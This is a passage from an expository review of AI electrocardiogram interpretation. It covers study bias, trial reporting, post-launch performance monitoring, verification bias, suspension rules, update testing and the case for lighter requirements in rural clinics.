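*Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) assessed 108 studies and rated 37 (34.3%) at high risk of bias and only 12 (11.1%) at low or low-to-moderate risk. Many of the studies lacked external validation, did not clearly separate training from test data, or reported calibration incompletely. These percentages mostly describe older work, because only eight of the studies came from a later search for research published after January 2023. The review may also be too lenient about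 labels. It rated no study at high risk of bias for outcome definitions, although many ECG datasets take their diagnoses from routine reports that began as software readings.

External validation is also rare in research on predicting sudden cardiac death, a task beyond ordinary ECG reading. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death* found it in only 5 of 20 studies.

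Randomised trials are reported more completely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials from all fields of medicine, and the median trial reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. Trials often left out some items, including the version of the algorithm. This omission is serious because without the version, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one that researchers tested.

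### Monitoring after launch

A network's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the network. The hospital may buy new ECG machines, a new clinic may send younger patients, or cardiologists may adopt a different definition of a finding. Doctors' behaviour can change too. For example, they may stop checking the network's reports after months of correct ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a prediction model used across the US veterans' health system whose positive predictive value fell over time.

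#### Early signs

A hospital can detect some warning signs before diagnoses are confirmed. For each finding and each ECG machine, it can track the share of recordings flagged, the spread of scores, the share of recordings the software rejects and how often doctors delete the finding. *Validation is not enough* recommends using such signals for early warning because confirmed diagnoses can take weeks or months to arrive.

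Suppose a network normally flags atrial fibrillation on 80 of 1,000 recordings a week. Chance alone would rarely take the count below 54 or above 106, so a week with 120 flags deserves an investigation. The cause may be a noisy machine or more patients with atrial fibrillation. Changes in rare findings take longer to detect. If the network normally flags five heart attacks a week, a fall by half would take about eight weeks to stand out from chance.

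#### Finding out what was really wrong

To measure accuracy, the hospital should have experts read a random sample of recordings without seeing the network's suggestions. A doctor's signed report is not an independent diagnosis, because the doctor saw the network's suggestion. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a similar check for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and warns that waiting for staff to report harm is unlikely to be enough.

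When experts re-read a random sample of ECGs, they find false alarms and common misses but few rare misses. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients have a heart attack and the network misses five. If experts re-read 500 of the unflagged recordings, they would find an average of 0.25 missed cases. The hospital should therefore also list everyone with a confirmed heart attack each month and check the network's output for their first ECG.

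Hospital records that miss some heart attacks can overstate the network's sensitivity. Suppose the network detects 85 of 100 heart attacks, and the hospital records only those confirmed by angiography. If all 85 of these patients have angiography but only five of the other 15 do, the records show 85 detected out of 90, a sensitivity of 94% instead of 85%. Blood tests and follow-up for everyone with chest pain, including those sent home, would reduce this error. *Validation is not enough* describes a related problem, in which treatment prompted by an alert changes the outcome later used to judge it. For example, if an early warning leads to treatment that prevents a death, a correct prediction of high risk can look like a false alarm.

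#### When to suspend a finding

The hospital should set its limits before launch and name a person with the authority to enforce them. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, reports that this responsibility is often unclear. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" for AI in radiology, and the same approach suits ECGs.

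If a technical fault, such as missing leads or wrong voltages, affects an urgent finding, the hospital should stop reporting that finding at once. Limits on other errors have to allow for chance. If a network's sensitivity for heart attacks is 90%, it will miss about five of 50 confirmed cases on average. Ten or more misses would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time, so ten would be a reasonable point at which to suspend the finding. A hospital could choose a lower limit for heart attacks and accept some unnecessary suspensions, but wait for stronger evidence before suspending axis deviation. Small hospitals may take a year to collect 50 cases, so they should combine their results with those of other hospitals that use the same version.

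A hospital can suspend one finding without switching off the whole system. But it must tell its doctors, and the ECG report should state that the software did not check for that finding. Otherwise doctors may take a missing flag to mean that the patient does not have the condition.

#### Testing an update

An update can improve a model's average accuracy but make it less accurate for one finding. Before replacing the old version, the hospital or manufacturer should run both versions on the same recent recordings and compare them for each finding. Experts need to read only the recordings on which the versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer. Suppose the versions disagree about atrial fibrillation on 200 of 10,000 recordings. If the new version is right on 120 of those and the old version on the other 80, the new version gives 40 more correct answers. This comparison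 cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the regular checks against independent diagnoses must continue.

Developers should replace some of the test recordings over time, because if they choose every update by its score on the same recordings, the score will gradually overstate the network's accuracy. After a successful comparison, the new version should run silently beside the old one for a while, and the hospital should be able to switch back. A small technical correction does not require a new randomised trial, but a change in who receives an urgent alert might.

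### The case for lighter requirements

Waiting for evidence can also harm patients. Suppose a group of rural clinics sees 50 heart attacks a year and has no staff trained to read ECGs well. If staff recognise 25 of them and a neural network would detect 40, each year of delay leaves 15 more heart attacks unrecognised. The relevant comparison is with the care these patients receive now, so a network that is worse than a cardiologist could still be a large improvement.

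*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* supports this argument for long recordings from portable devices. The network missed arrhythmias in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, whereas technicians missed them in 44.3, although the network raised more false alarms. The study could not count arrhythmias that both missed, so both true rates may be higher. The difference is still large, even though the technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring.

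Supporters of lighter rules can also point out that hospitals already use rule-based programs that never went through all these stages. If a network makes fewer serious errors than the old program on local recordings, and doctors use it in the same way, requiring a randomised trial would only keep the worse program in use. A silent run and close monitoring should be enough in that case.

A clinic with no expert reader has nobody to catch the network's mistakes. Its patients and ECG machines may also differ most from those in the training data, and a false alarm may send a patient on a long ambulance journey. Such a clinic can reasonably start using the network before a randomised trial has finished, but it first needs evidence that the network works on its own recordings.

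Remote experts can often both catch the software's errors and provide evidence of its accuracy. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* describes a service for six health facilities in Goiânia, Brazil. When the software detected ST-segment changes that suggested a heart attack, it moved the ECG up the list for cardiologists in São Paulo, who decided whether to start an emergency transfer. If software like this misses a heart attack, a cardiologist still reads the ECG, but later. The service can also continually check the software against the cardiologists' diagnoses, as long as some cardiologists read the ECGs without seeing its output.

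Where even remote reading is impossible, a health service can introduce the network in a few clinics at a time, in random order, and use the clinics still waiting as the comparison group. Few services could equip and train all their clinics at once anyway.
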